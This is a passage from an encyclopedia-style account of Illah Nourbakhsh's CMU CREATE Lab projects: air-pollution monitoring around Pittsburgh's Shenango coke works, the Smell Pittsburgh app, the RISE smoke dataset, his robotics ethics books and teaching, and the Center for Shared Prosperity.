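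With UNESCO, the project gave GigaPan mounts to students in Pittsburgh, South Africa, and Trinidad and Tobago so they could photograph their surroundings and share the results. Sargent hoped this would give the students deeper connections to other cultures. Scientists used the mounts to document redwood canopies, volcanoes and glaciers, and Pennsylvania's tourism board used them at Civil War sites. The most famous image, of Barack Obama's inauguration, drew nearly 10 million views.

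In 2008 GigaPan became the basis of a private company, GigaPan Systems, which sold a range of mounts called EPIC. The CREATE Lab still lists GigaPan among its projects, but it is unclear whether the company still makes the mounts.

### Arts & Bots

The lab's school programme Arts & Bots brings robotics into subjects that don't normally involve it. It grew out of Robot Diaries, a project for middle-school girls that Nourbakhsh and others had described by 2007. By 2016 teachers had used robotics in English and health classes, and one study of how they did so is titled *Robots and Romeo and Juliet*.

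The researchers trained teachers, developed a test of pupils' attitudes towards robotics, and published evaluations of the programme in 2015 and 2017. Nourbakhsh and other members of the lab wrote both, so neither is independent. The CREATE Lab's list shows that the programme spread into ordinary classes, but not how much pupils learned.

### Watching the coke works

The lab's best-documented community project began with Allegheny County Clean Air Now (ACCAN), a group of residents who lived near the Shenango works on Neville Island, just outside Pittsburgh. The plant baked coal into coke, a fuel for blast furnaces. Residents complained of breathing problems and of burning smells that forced them to close their windows at night. They could see smoke leaking from the plant, but they struggled to tell regulators exactly when it had leaked or how it had affected their air.

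In January 2015 the lab installed a camera in a volunteer's home and pointed it at the ovens. It took a picture every five seconds, about 17,000 a day, which software turned into a time-lapse video that anyone could search and enlarge. Hsu, Dille and colleagues (2018), in *Community-Empowered Air Quality Monitoring System*, describe how the residents' complaints about each version shaped the next:

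- Screenshots could not show how the smoke moved or how long it lasted, so the lab added a tool for making short animated images.
- Pictures of smoke did not show its effect on the neighbourhood, so the lab added readings of fine particles from a government monitor, along with residents' reports of bad smells.
- Searching the video by hand took too long, so the lab wrote a program to detect smoke and make the animations automatically. It also put six sensors of its own in the community.

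The finished website displayed all of this alongside wind data. A resident could show smoke leaving the ovens, the wind carrying it towards houses, particle readings rising there, and neighbours reporting the smell, which together would have been harder to dismiss than any one of them alone.

The residents were preparing for a public meeting with the county health department and the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). According to Hsu and Nourbakhsh, the data and the residents' personal stories put pressure on the regulators to respond at the meeting. A November 2015 newspaper article they cite reported that regulators were reviewing whether Shenango had complied with a 2012 legal settlement.

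A camera's effect on the wider public is less obvious. In *Livestreaming Pollution*, Huet-Vaughn, Muller and Hsu (2018) compared complaints to the regulator when a camera was recording an industrial plant and when it was not. The camera did not change the number of complaints about that plant, but people made more complaints about steel plants elsewhere in the area while it was active.

### Why the coke works closed

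On 17 December 2015 the owner, DTE Energy Services (2015), announced that it would close Shenango in mid-January because of a sharp downturn in the North American steel industry. The Carnegie Corporation's profile mentions the closure right after describing the residents' evidence, so a reader could easily assume that the evidence led to the closure.

The commercial explanation is much better supported. Shenango's main customer, AK Steel, had begun shutting down the blast furnace that used its coke. WESA, a Pittsburgh radio station, reported that the plant had gone from six buyers in 2012 to two in 2015 and then to none. In 2016 the US Department of Labor denied the workers aid meant for people who lose their jobs because of foreign trade, but it later reversed this decision. The department's *Notice of Revised Determination on Reconsideration* (2017) found that losing business with a customer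 whose own workers had qualified for the aid had "contributed importantly" to the job losses.

Pollution had cost the owner money. DTE agreed in 2012 to pay $1.75 million to settle air and water complaints, and Shenango agreed in 2014 to a $300,000 fine and more than $1 million of new emission controls. One worker told TribLIVE that the ovens were old and that the owners did not want to put money into them. These costs could have made the plant less worth saving. But Aupperlee reported in *DTE will shut down Shenango coke plant near Pittsburgh in mid-January* that a month before the announcement, a DTE executive had said the company would keep the plant open and invest millions of dollars. The closure surprised both the union and the Group Against Smog and Pollution (GASP), a local environmental organisation that had sued Shenango over its emissions.

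The monitoring therefore probably helped residents get a public answer from their regulators, but there is no good evidence that it closed the plant, which had no customers and would have closed anyway. When it closed, 173 people lost their jobs, while an ACCAN founder with cardiovascular disease called the closure an early Christmas present.

### Smell Pittsburgh

In autumn 2016, the lab released Smell Pittsburgh, a phone app for the whole city based on the smell reports from the Shenango project. A user rates a smell from 1 ("just fine") to 5 and can add a description and any symptoms. The app records the time and place, sends the report to the county health department, and shows it on a public map with its exact location blurred.

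The Smell Pittsburgh app collected 8,720 reports in 2017, compared with the 796 complaints the health department collected in 2016. All the app's reports included a location, which nearly half of the department's complaints lacked. By June 2019, the app had 6,670 users and 26,556 reports (Hsu, Cross and colleagues, *Smell Pittsburgh*, 2019). The most active 9 percent of users submitted 56 percent of the reports, while 45 percent of users only looked at the map.

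The lab also used the reports to predict bad smells. Every hour, a program took the latest readings of wind and pollutants from twelve government monitoring stations and estimated whether a "smell event" would occur in the next eight hours. To define an event, the researchers added up the ratings above 2 in that period and set a threshold of 40, or roughly ten reports rated 4. They trained the program on 48 weeks of data, tested it on the following week, then moved forward a week and repeated the process.

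When the best version predicted an event, it was right 87 percent of the time, but it predicted only 59 percent of the events that occurred. A simpler model, readable as a series of yes-or-no questions, pointed to a cause for about 30 percent of the events. Those events tended to follow high readings of hydrogen sulphide, which smells of rotten eggs, at a monitor in Liberty, south-east of the city, when the wind blew from certain directions.

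The program predicted complaints, and each alert asked people to "report smells you notice", so an alert could help produce the reports that made it correct. In the two hours after a correct alert, users sent a median of 16 reports, compared with 3 after an event that the program had missed. Alerts might have prompted the extra reports, or the program might catch the worst smells more easily. The researchers still found a difference after adjusting for weather and pollution, but they acknowledged that they could not prove that the alerts caused it. They had decided against a randomised trial because they considered it unethical to give some residents less information about their air.

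They also surveyed 25 users, mostly well-educated activists. The users' median confidence in their ability to improve air quality rose from 3.50 to 4.13 on a five-point scale. However, they gave both ratings at the same time, rating from memory how they had felt before they knew about the app. One user complained of sending dozens of reports without ever hearing from the health department.

In July 2018 activists brought a 230-foot printed scroll of more than 11,000 complaints to a meeting of the county's Board of Health. A senior health official said that coke plants would face stricter standards for every part of their operation. Hsu, Cross and colleagues conclude that the scroll forced regulators to respond publicly. That is a reasonable reading of the meeting, though a promise of stricter rules does not show that the air became cleaner.

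### Teaching a computer to recognise smoke

The Shenango camera became part of Breathe Cam, a network that has recorded the air over south-western Pennsylvania since 2014 with money from the Heinz Endowments. The lab later added cameras in the Mon Valley, the steelmaking district along the Monongahela River, because many of the smells people reported seemed to come from there, according to CMU Robotics Institute's *New Mon Valley Breathe Cams Document Sources of Visual Pollution*.

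The lab needed thousands of examples to train a better smoke detector that could search so much video automatically. Earlier collections were small and mostly showed fires or laboratory smoke. In *Project RISE*, Hsu, Huang and colleagues (2020) assembled 12,567 clips of three industrial sites from 30 days across two years. Each clip compresses about six minutes into 36 frames, and 41 percent of the clips show smoke. The main difficulty is that coke plants also release steam, which can look very similar to smoke.

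Volunteers labelled the clips on a website, 16 to a page. Researchers had already labelled four of the 16, and the system discarded the whole page if a volunteer got any of those wrong. At least two volunteers checked each clip, and a third settled any disagreement.

Residents did less of this work than the term "citizen science" might suggest. Researchers labelled 42 percent of the clips and reviewed volunteers' answers for another 38 percent, leaving 20 percent to volunteers alone. Seven of the 60 volunteers whose work passed the check did 86 percent of that work. The researchers also gave 720 clips to paid online workers. Fourteen of these workers finished in about 12 hours, and the more careful ones were about as accurate as the volunteers. Hsu and colleagues still preferred volunteers, because paying strangers does not help build an informed community that can act on the results.

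The best detector was right 86 percent of the time when it reported smoke, and it found 79 percent of the smoky clips. Most of the tests were fairly demanding because they used camera views that were not in its training data. The detector made surprisingly little use of movement, since shuffling the frames of each clip barely reduced the accuracy of a closely related version. All the clips were filmed in daylight at three sites, so the detector was not tested at night and might do worse at other plants.

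The researchers deployed the detector, and activists and health officials began using it to compile a list of severe pollution events. Others could also use the clips. *STCNet* (2020) presents a different smoke detector and tests it on RISE. Hsu has since moved to the University of Amsterdam and published a similar collection of images with a student there (Hsu and Touska, *IJmond Industrial Smoke Segmentation Dataset*, 2026).

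### EarthTime and recent work

EarthTime, another of the lab's tools, displays data on maps that change over time. Housing advocates in Pittsburgh have used it to combine maps of the city with census figures, and in 2020 the lab used it to show the spread of COVID-19.

In November 2025 the lab published a report on steel jobs in the Mon Valley. Steelworkers there earned 91 percent more than the county average in 2022, up from about 25 percent more in 2000, but only about 4 percent of them lived in the towns that contain or border the mills. The lab modeled how pollution spreads and found that more than 80,000 people, about 330 of them steelworkers, lived in the zone of heaviest exposure. Lindahl (2026) notes in *CMU Tech Helps Experts Examine Steel's Impact on Environment, Economic Opportunity* that the researchers did not claim that pollution had caused the towns' economic decline. The Community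 Foundation for the Alleghenies supported the work.

In 2025 members of the lab published a study of preschool children using physical devices designed to help them manage their emotions. In February 2026 the lab and GASP issued a report on estimating emissions of hazardous air pollutants, which drew on smell reports and community-owned monitors.

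## Books, ethics teaching and current posts

Nourbakhsh was already teaching the ethics of robotics in the early 1990s, as part of robot programming classes. Twenty years later he began writing about the subject for general readers. He worried that if armies and companies kept funding most robotics, its effects on people would not be a priority.

### Robot Futures

MIT Press published *Robot Futures* in 2013. Each chapter opens with a short fictional scene and then analyses the problem it illustrates. The early chapters describe a near and fairly likely future, and the later ones are more speculative. Nourbakhsh defines robotics broadly, as the ways in which anything can perceive the world, make sense of it and act on it, so his robots include billboards.

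The first chapter, on advertising, starts with A/B testing, in which a website shows different versions of a page to different visitors and keeps the more successful one. Software makes the comparison automatically, so nobody has to understand why the winning version works. Shops had only loyalty cards to learn about their customers, but Nourbakhsh imagines displays that watch passers-by, choose an advertisement to suit each one and record the response. *Robot Futures examines societal implications of revolutions in tech* (2013) describes his example of a drive-through restaurant system, then on trial, that recognised customers' cars and tracked what they bought. Such a system could tell the cooks to start a regular customer's fries as the car pulled in, saving time and reducing food waste. But central software that combined many such records could also learn how to make people want things,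 and Nourbakhsh expected political campaigns to use it too. By 2026 companies were constantly running A/B tests on phones and websites, but displays that recognise individual passers-by had not become an ordinary part of shopping.

Another chapter, on attention, describes a man who holds three conversations around the world at once. AI handles the pleasantries and scheduling and alerts him only when he is needed. Nourbakhsh asks whether someone who can be in many places at once is fully present in any of them. In 2026, AI assistants can do much of this routine work, though mostly in writing and without a robot body. His 2013 scenario of "robot smog", in which cheap homemade robots clutter parks and streets, has not happened.

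The book's warnings about power mostly concern responsibility. As robotic systems become more complex, more people share responsibility for each one, and it becomes harder to say who caused a failure. Some robots can also switch between human and autonomous control, so a person dealing with one may not know whether anyone is operating it. As remedies, Nourbakhsh proposes funding for socially useful projects, training that makes young roboticists aware of the cultural side of their work, and collaboration with social scientists.

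In *Bot Like Me*, Horning (2013) objected that Nourbakhsh's scenarios contradict one another. In the advertising chapter, companies use robots to control the public, while in the chapter on robot smog, the public builds robots that nobody controls. Because Nourbakhsh treats each future separately, he never asks which is more likely or whether one might hold back the other. This criticism is fair if the book is read as a forecast, but less so if it is read as a set of warnings, since a society could take precautions against both futures.

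Horning's criticism of the remedies is harder to answer. Nourbakhsh writes that institutions' goals never align perfectly with those of society as a whole, and Horning replies that society as a whole is always divided. Better training for engineers cannot settle a conflict of interest between a company and its workers; that takes political action. Horning also detects a paternalistic preference for scientists who build robots to meet a community's needs over individuals who build their own. The CREATE Lab's work at the Shenango coke plant partly fits that description, since the lab wrote the software but the residents chose the problem.

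Nourbakhsh also wrote *Parenting for Technology Futures*, which he published as an Amazon paperback. MIT Press published the other books listed in his university biography.

### The Foreign Affairs essay

In 2015 the magazine Foreign Affairs ran a group of articles on robots. The editor's introduction, *Hi Robot*, grouped Nourbakhsh with the roboticist Daniela Rus; the MIT researchers Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee, who asked whether human workers would become obsolete; and the columnist Martin Wolf, who thought the effects of new technology were greatly overestimated.

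Nourbakhsh's essay *Coming Robot Dystopia* (2015) argues that society is poorly prepared for robots in public spaces. Factory robots used to work behind fences, but once robots work among people, their treatment of those people depends largely on how much their designers know and care about ethics. He wrote that hardly any American robotics degrees required in-depth study of ethics. He did not expect the law to fill the gap, because it was falling further behind every year. He gave the example of a household robot that learns from its owner and then injures someone. Its behaviour comes partly from its original program and partly from its "upbringing", so it is unclear whether to blame the owner or the maker. Governments have since passed laws on AI, including the European Union's AI Act of 2024, but they have not settled every such question.

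The essay made several forecasts:

- **Wheelchairs.** Nourbakhsh expected robotic legs to bring about the end of the wheelchair within two decades, or by about 2035. In 2026 wheelchairs are still in everyday use and robotic legs are uncommon.
- **Enhancement.** He expected able-bodied people to want such devices too, and saw no serious obstacle to computers that send signals into the brain to improve its abilities. This could greatly widen the gap between rich and poor. In 2026 brain implants are still for patients and research volunteers.
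- **Billboards.** He wrote that "in the coming years" advertisements would track people's pupils from metres away. They are not a common sight in 2026.
- **Work.** He thought almost every job would be at risk, possibly leading to higher unemployment and inequality. By 2026 AI could do much skilled office work, but mass unemployment had not followed.
- **Conversation.** He expected machines to become people's usual partners in conversation, with robot hosts in restaurants and robot mechanics. Talking to machines is ordinary in 2026, but people mostly do it through chatbots.

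He was most concerned about "mediocre robot intelligence" and less about a superhuman machine. He argued that if people constantly deal with machines without knowing how much a human is involved, they will start to treat robots and people alike, and their sense of identity will suffer.

The essay proposes that computer science departments require ethics and some sociology for every degree, just as civil engineering departments require ethics because a badly designed bridge can kill people. It also proposes that designers distinguish appliances from agents. An appliance follows fixed directions, so it should not have a face or express feelings. A robotic vacuum cleaner, for example, should not tell its owner that it missed him. An agent forms goals and makes decisions, so people must be able to question it about its knowledge and goals.

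Nourbakhsh's own museum robots do not fit neatly into either category. Joe Historybot navigated on its own but told visitors scripted jokes. Machines that can explain themselves have also proved harder to build than the essay suggests. Chatbots in 2026 readily answer questions about their reasons, but their answers do not reliably show how they reached a decision.

### AI and Humanity

Nourbakhsh's early ethics lessons grew into a full course, Ethics and Robotics, which at first focused on power and the use of robots and computers in war and state control. He put the material online, and other institutions used it. He has also headed Carnegie Mellon's master's programme in robotics and served as the Robotics Institute's associate director for faculty.

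In autumn 2017 he and Jennifer Keating, who taught in the university's humanities college, started a first-year course called Artificial Intelligence and Humanity. Half of the 32 students came from computer science and robotics, and the other half from the humanities and social sciences. In their article *Teaching Artificial Intelligence and Humanity*, Keating and Nourbakhsh (2018) explained why they thought the two groups should study together.

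The article starts with Watson, an IBM computer system that became famous for playing the quiz show *Jeopardy!* and that the company later promoted for medicine. A researcher had said that Watson could "read, understand and learn". Keating and Nourbakhsh discuss this claim alongside the autobiography of Frederick Douglass, who escaped from slavery. When Douglass went to live with a Mr. and Mrs. Auld as a boy, Mrs. Auld began teaching him to read, but her husband stopped her, saying that it was unlawful and unsafe to teach a slave. Reading gave Douglass a way to claim the standing that slavery denied him. Slaveholders had refused to recognise agency and intelligence in people they used as tools, and journalists were now attributing those qualities to an actual tool.

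Keating and Nourbakhsh argue that describing machines as people has practical effects, but they do not claim that a machine is in the position of a slave. If the law treats a self-driving car as a person liable for its own accidents, the company and its engineers may escape responsibility, much as corporate personhood has protected individuals. This argument is in tension with the 2015 essay, in which Nourbakhsh wanted humanlike robots to "accept direct accountability". It is closer to Horning's 2013 view that the broader the idea of a robot becomes, the more people can blame on robots.

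The article was less sceptical about Watson's abilities. It stated that the system rivalled a practising physician at processing data. However, Watson never filled the medical role IBM had advertised, and IBM sold its Watson Health data business in 2022.

The course used a list of keywords to connect the history and current state of AI to the humanities. The idea came from Raymond Williams's *Keywords*, which traces how the meanings of important words have changed. Students examined how memoirs, science fiction, documentaries and dystopian television portray power between people. They then used the keywords to map how a technology affects society. At the end, groups made "futuring" projects, mixed-media stories about how people and machines might live together.

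The course became the basis of the textbook *AI and Humanity*, which MIT Press published in 2020. Nourbakhsh and Keating recorded interviews with 22 people to accompany the book, including Rus and Microsoft's Eric Horvitz, according to CMU Robotics Institute (2020). First-year students could take the course in place of freshman English, and over three years they gave it an average rating of 4.63 out of 5. *R. U. Robot Ready?*, from AAC&U, an association of American colleges, mentions the course alongside Carnegie Mellon's AI degree, which includes ethics modules, and a minor in the human effects of future technologies.

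### Who should teach ethics to engineers?

The Nation's *Fixing Tech's Ethics Problem Starts in the Classroom* reports that the accrediting body for American engineering programmes had required them to cover professional responsibility for decades, but that they did so in very different ways. Technical courses often left ethics out. One study of 186 machine learning syllabuses found it in only 22.

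In *AI ethics* (2021), subtitled "a call to faculty", Nourbakhsh argued for integrating ethics into AI education and development. His citations include a book on drones, reports that Amazon staff listened to people's conversations with Alexa, and an account of Harvard's programme for putting ethics lessons into computing courses.

In *Teaching Ethics by Teaching Ethics Pedagogy* (2022), Victoria Dean, also of the Robotics Institute, and Nourbakhsh made a practical proposal for teaching ethics. A separate ethics course allows for depth, but students may not connect it with their daily work. Lessons inside a technical course are more relevant, but instructors often lack the time and expertise to write them. Dean and Nourbakhsh therefore had the students in their ethics course write lessons for other courses.

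They tried this on Zoom in spring 2021 with 22 participants from 12 departments, including serving members of the military and people who refused military research funding, as Nourbakhsh's lab does. The class spent two weeks on how to teach. Thirteen instructors then offered 16 courses, and 11 pairs of students each chose a course and revised their lesson with advice from its instructor.

One pair wrote a session for a data science course about 23andMe, the genetic testing company. They chose the case because it had unforeseen consequences and no clear villain. Students play the people involved, discuss what they could have done differently, then write an email to their boss at a fictional company raising concerns about its direction. Another pair wrote short scenarios for an introductory systems course that 1,500 students take each year. Before each of six lectures, students read a scenario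 and say what they would do. They discuss it with their neighbours in class and afterwards record whether they have changed their minds.

The students rated the ethics course 4.94 out of 5, compared with a department average of 4.41. Of the nine instructors who answered a survey, four were very likely to use the lessons, four were likely to and one was neutral. These results show that people liked the project, but not whether instructors went on to use the lessons or whether anyone reasoned better about ethics afterwards. The instructors were volunteers, so they were probably more interested in ethics than their colleagues. Dean and Nourbakhsh predicted that the lessons "will serve thousands of students" but did not report whether they did.

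The most serious objection is that technical faculty have no training in ethics. *Socially Responsible Computing in an Introductory Course* (2024) lists this among the persistent barriers, along with lack of time and the belief that ethics lies outside computing. Dean and Nourbakhsh's plan gives an instructor a finished lesson, but the instructor still has to lead the discussion and respond to students' bad arguments. Halfway through the course, 9 of 21 students asked for more current reading or harder questions, and some of them wanted formal ethics texts.

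Harvard dealt with the lack of expertise more directly by having philosophers write and teach the lessons, which it piloted in 14 courses. That requires philosophers and money to pay them, whereas Dean and Nourbakhsh's plan needs only an existing ethics course and willing colleagues. *Student/Faculty Partnerships to Teach Computing Ethics Beyond the Computer Science Classroom* (Muchuwa and Wilson, 2026) describes a later, similar course in which students also helped to design ethics teaching. The students were very positive about it, though some felt that they and the faculty had not shared the work evenly.

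### The Center for Shared Prosperity

Since 2021 Nourbakhsh has also tried to change how the university treats its neighbours. NEXTpittsburgh's *The Heinz Endowments commits $30 million to CMU initiative* quotes him as saying that many urban universities have "unacceptable levels of poverty" around them. He runs the Center for Shared Prosperity, which is meant to let residents and university staff work on such problems as equals.

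The Heinz Endowments committed $30 million over six years, the largest grant in its history, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *Carnegie Mellon, Heinz Endowments Launch Initiative to Promote Economic Empowerment* (2021). Part of the money is for a permanent endowment. The foundation would consider a large gift only if the work involved the local community.

A community committee chooses the projects. Local people nominated more than 80 candidates, and Nourbakhsh met the Center's invitees in groups of four to explain the duties and the pay. The Center for Shared Prosperity's *Annual Report 2021* (2021) states that 35 agreed to serve, while WESA's *Heinz Endowments, CMU Launch Center to Research Equity, Economic Empowerment in Pittsburgh* (2021) reports 37 members. The members include housing and transit activists, heads of charities, residents, and university and foundation staff.

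The Center pays for pilot projects and then looks for other funders to take over the successful ones, so that it can start new ones. Its early projects included a voter turnout campaign, a study of cooperative housing and a 12-week workshop for people leaving prison, which covers computer skills, résumés and personal finance. According to the Center for Shared Prosperity's *Fiscal Year 2023 Annual Report* (2023), the workshop had 18 graduates, some of whom had enrolled in a trade school or registered to vote. The report credits the voting campaign with raising turnout, but its account of the campaign gives no turnout figures.

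According to the same report, faculty were the hardest group to involve in the partnership, and students had done most of the work. The Center was trying to make community work count towards promotion and tenure, and expected results in two or three years. A plan to work with the Chamber of Commerce had stalled after the Center's corporate contacts lost their jobs.

Inequality persists in Pittsburgh. In *Pittsburgh's tech boom isn't reaching every neighborhood, and many locals are skeptical*, Crow (2026) reported on a survey of 200 residents that found discontent. The Center had an average of $5 million a year, some of it for the endowment, so it could hardly have changed this by itself.

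### Posts and honours

Sources give different titles for Nourbakhsh's chair at Carnegie Mellon University. In July 2026 his staff profile listed him as Kavcic-Moura Professor of Robotics, and the Robotics Institute's page listed him as Kavčić-Moura Professor of Computer Science. An undated World Economic Forum profile and the Council of Independent Colleges' *Illah R. Nourbakhsh* call him K&L Gates Professor of Ethics and Computational Technologies. The Forum's profile mentions the Center for Shared Prosperity, so it was written or updated in 2021 or later. The K&L Gates title is most likely the older one, and he probably changed chairs between 2021 and July 2026.

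The July 2026 staff profile lists him as director of the CREATE Lab in its heading and as co-director in the biography below. He was certainly still leading the lab, but the profile does not make clear whether he shared the post. It also lists him as executive director of the Center for Shared Prosperity.

The National Academy of Sciences named him a Kavli Fellow in 2009, and he entered the June Harless West Virginia Hall of Fame in 2013. According to the same profile, he is a trustee of the Claude Worthington Benedum Foundation and chairs both the Southwestern Pennsylvania Environmental Health Project and Airviz, a company that works on home air quality.
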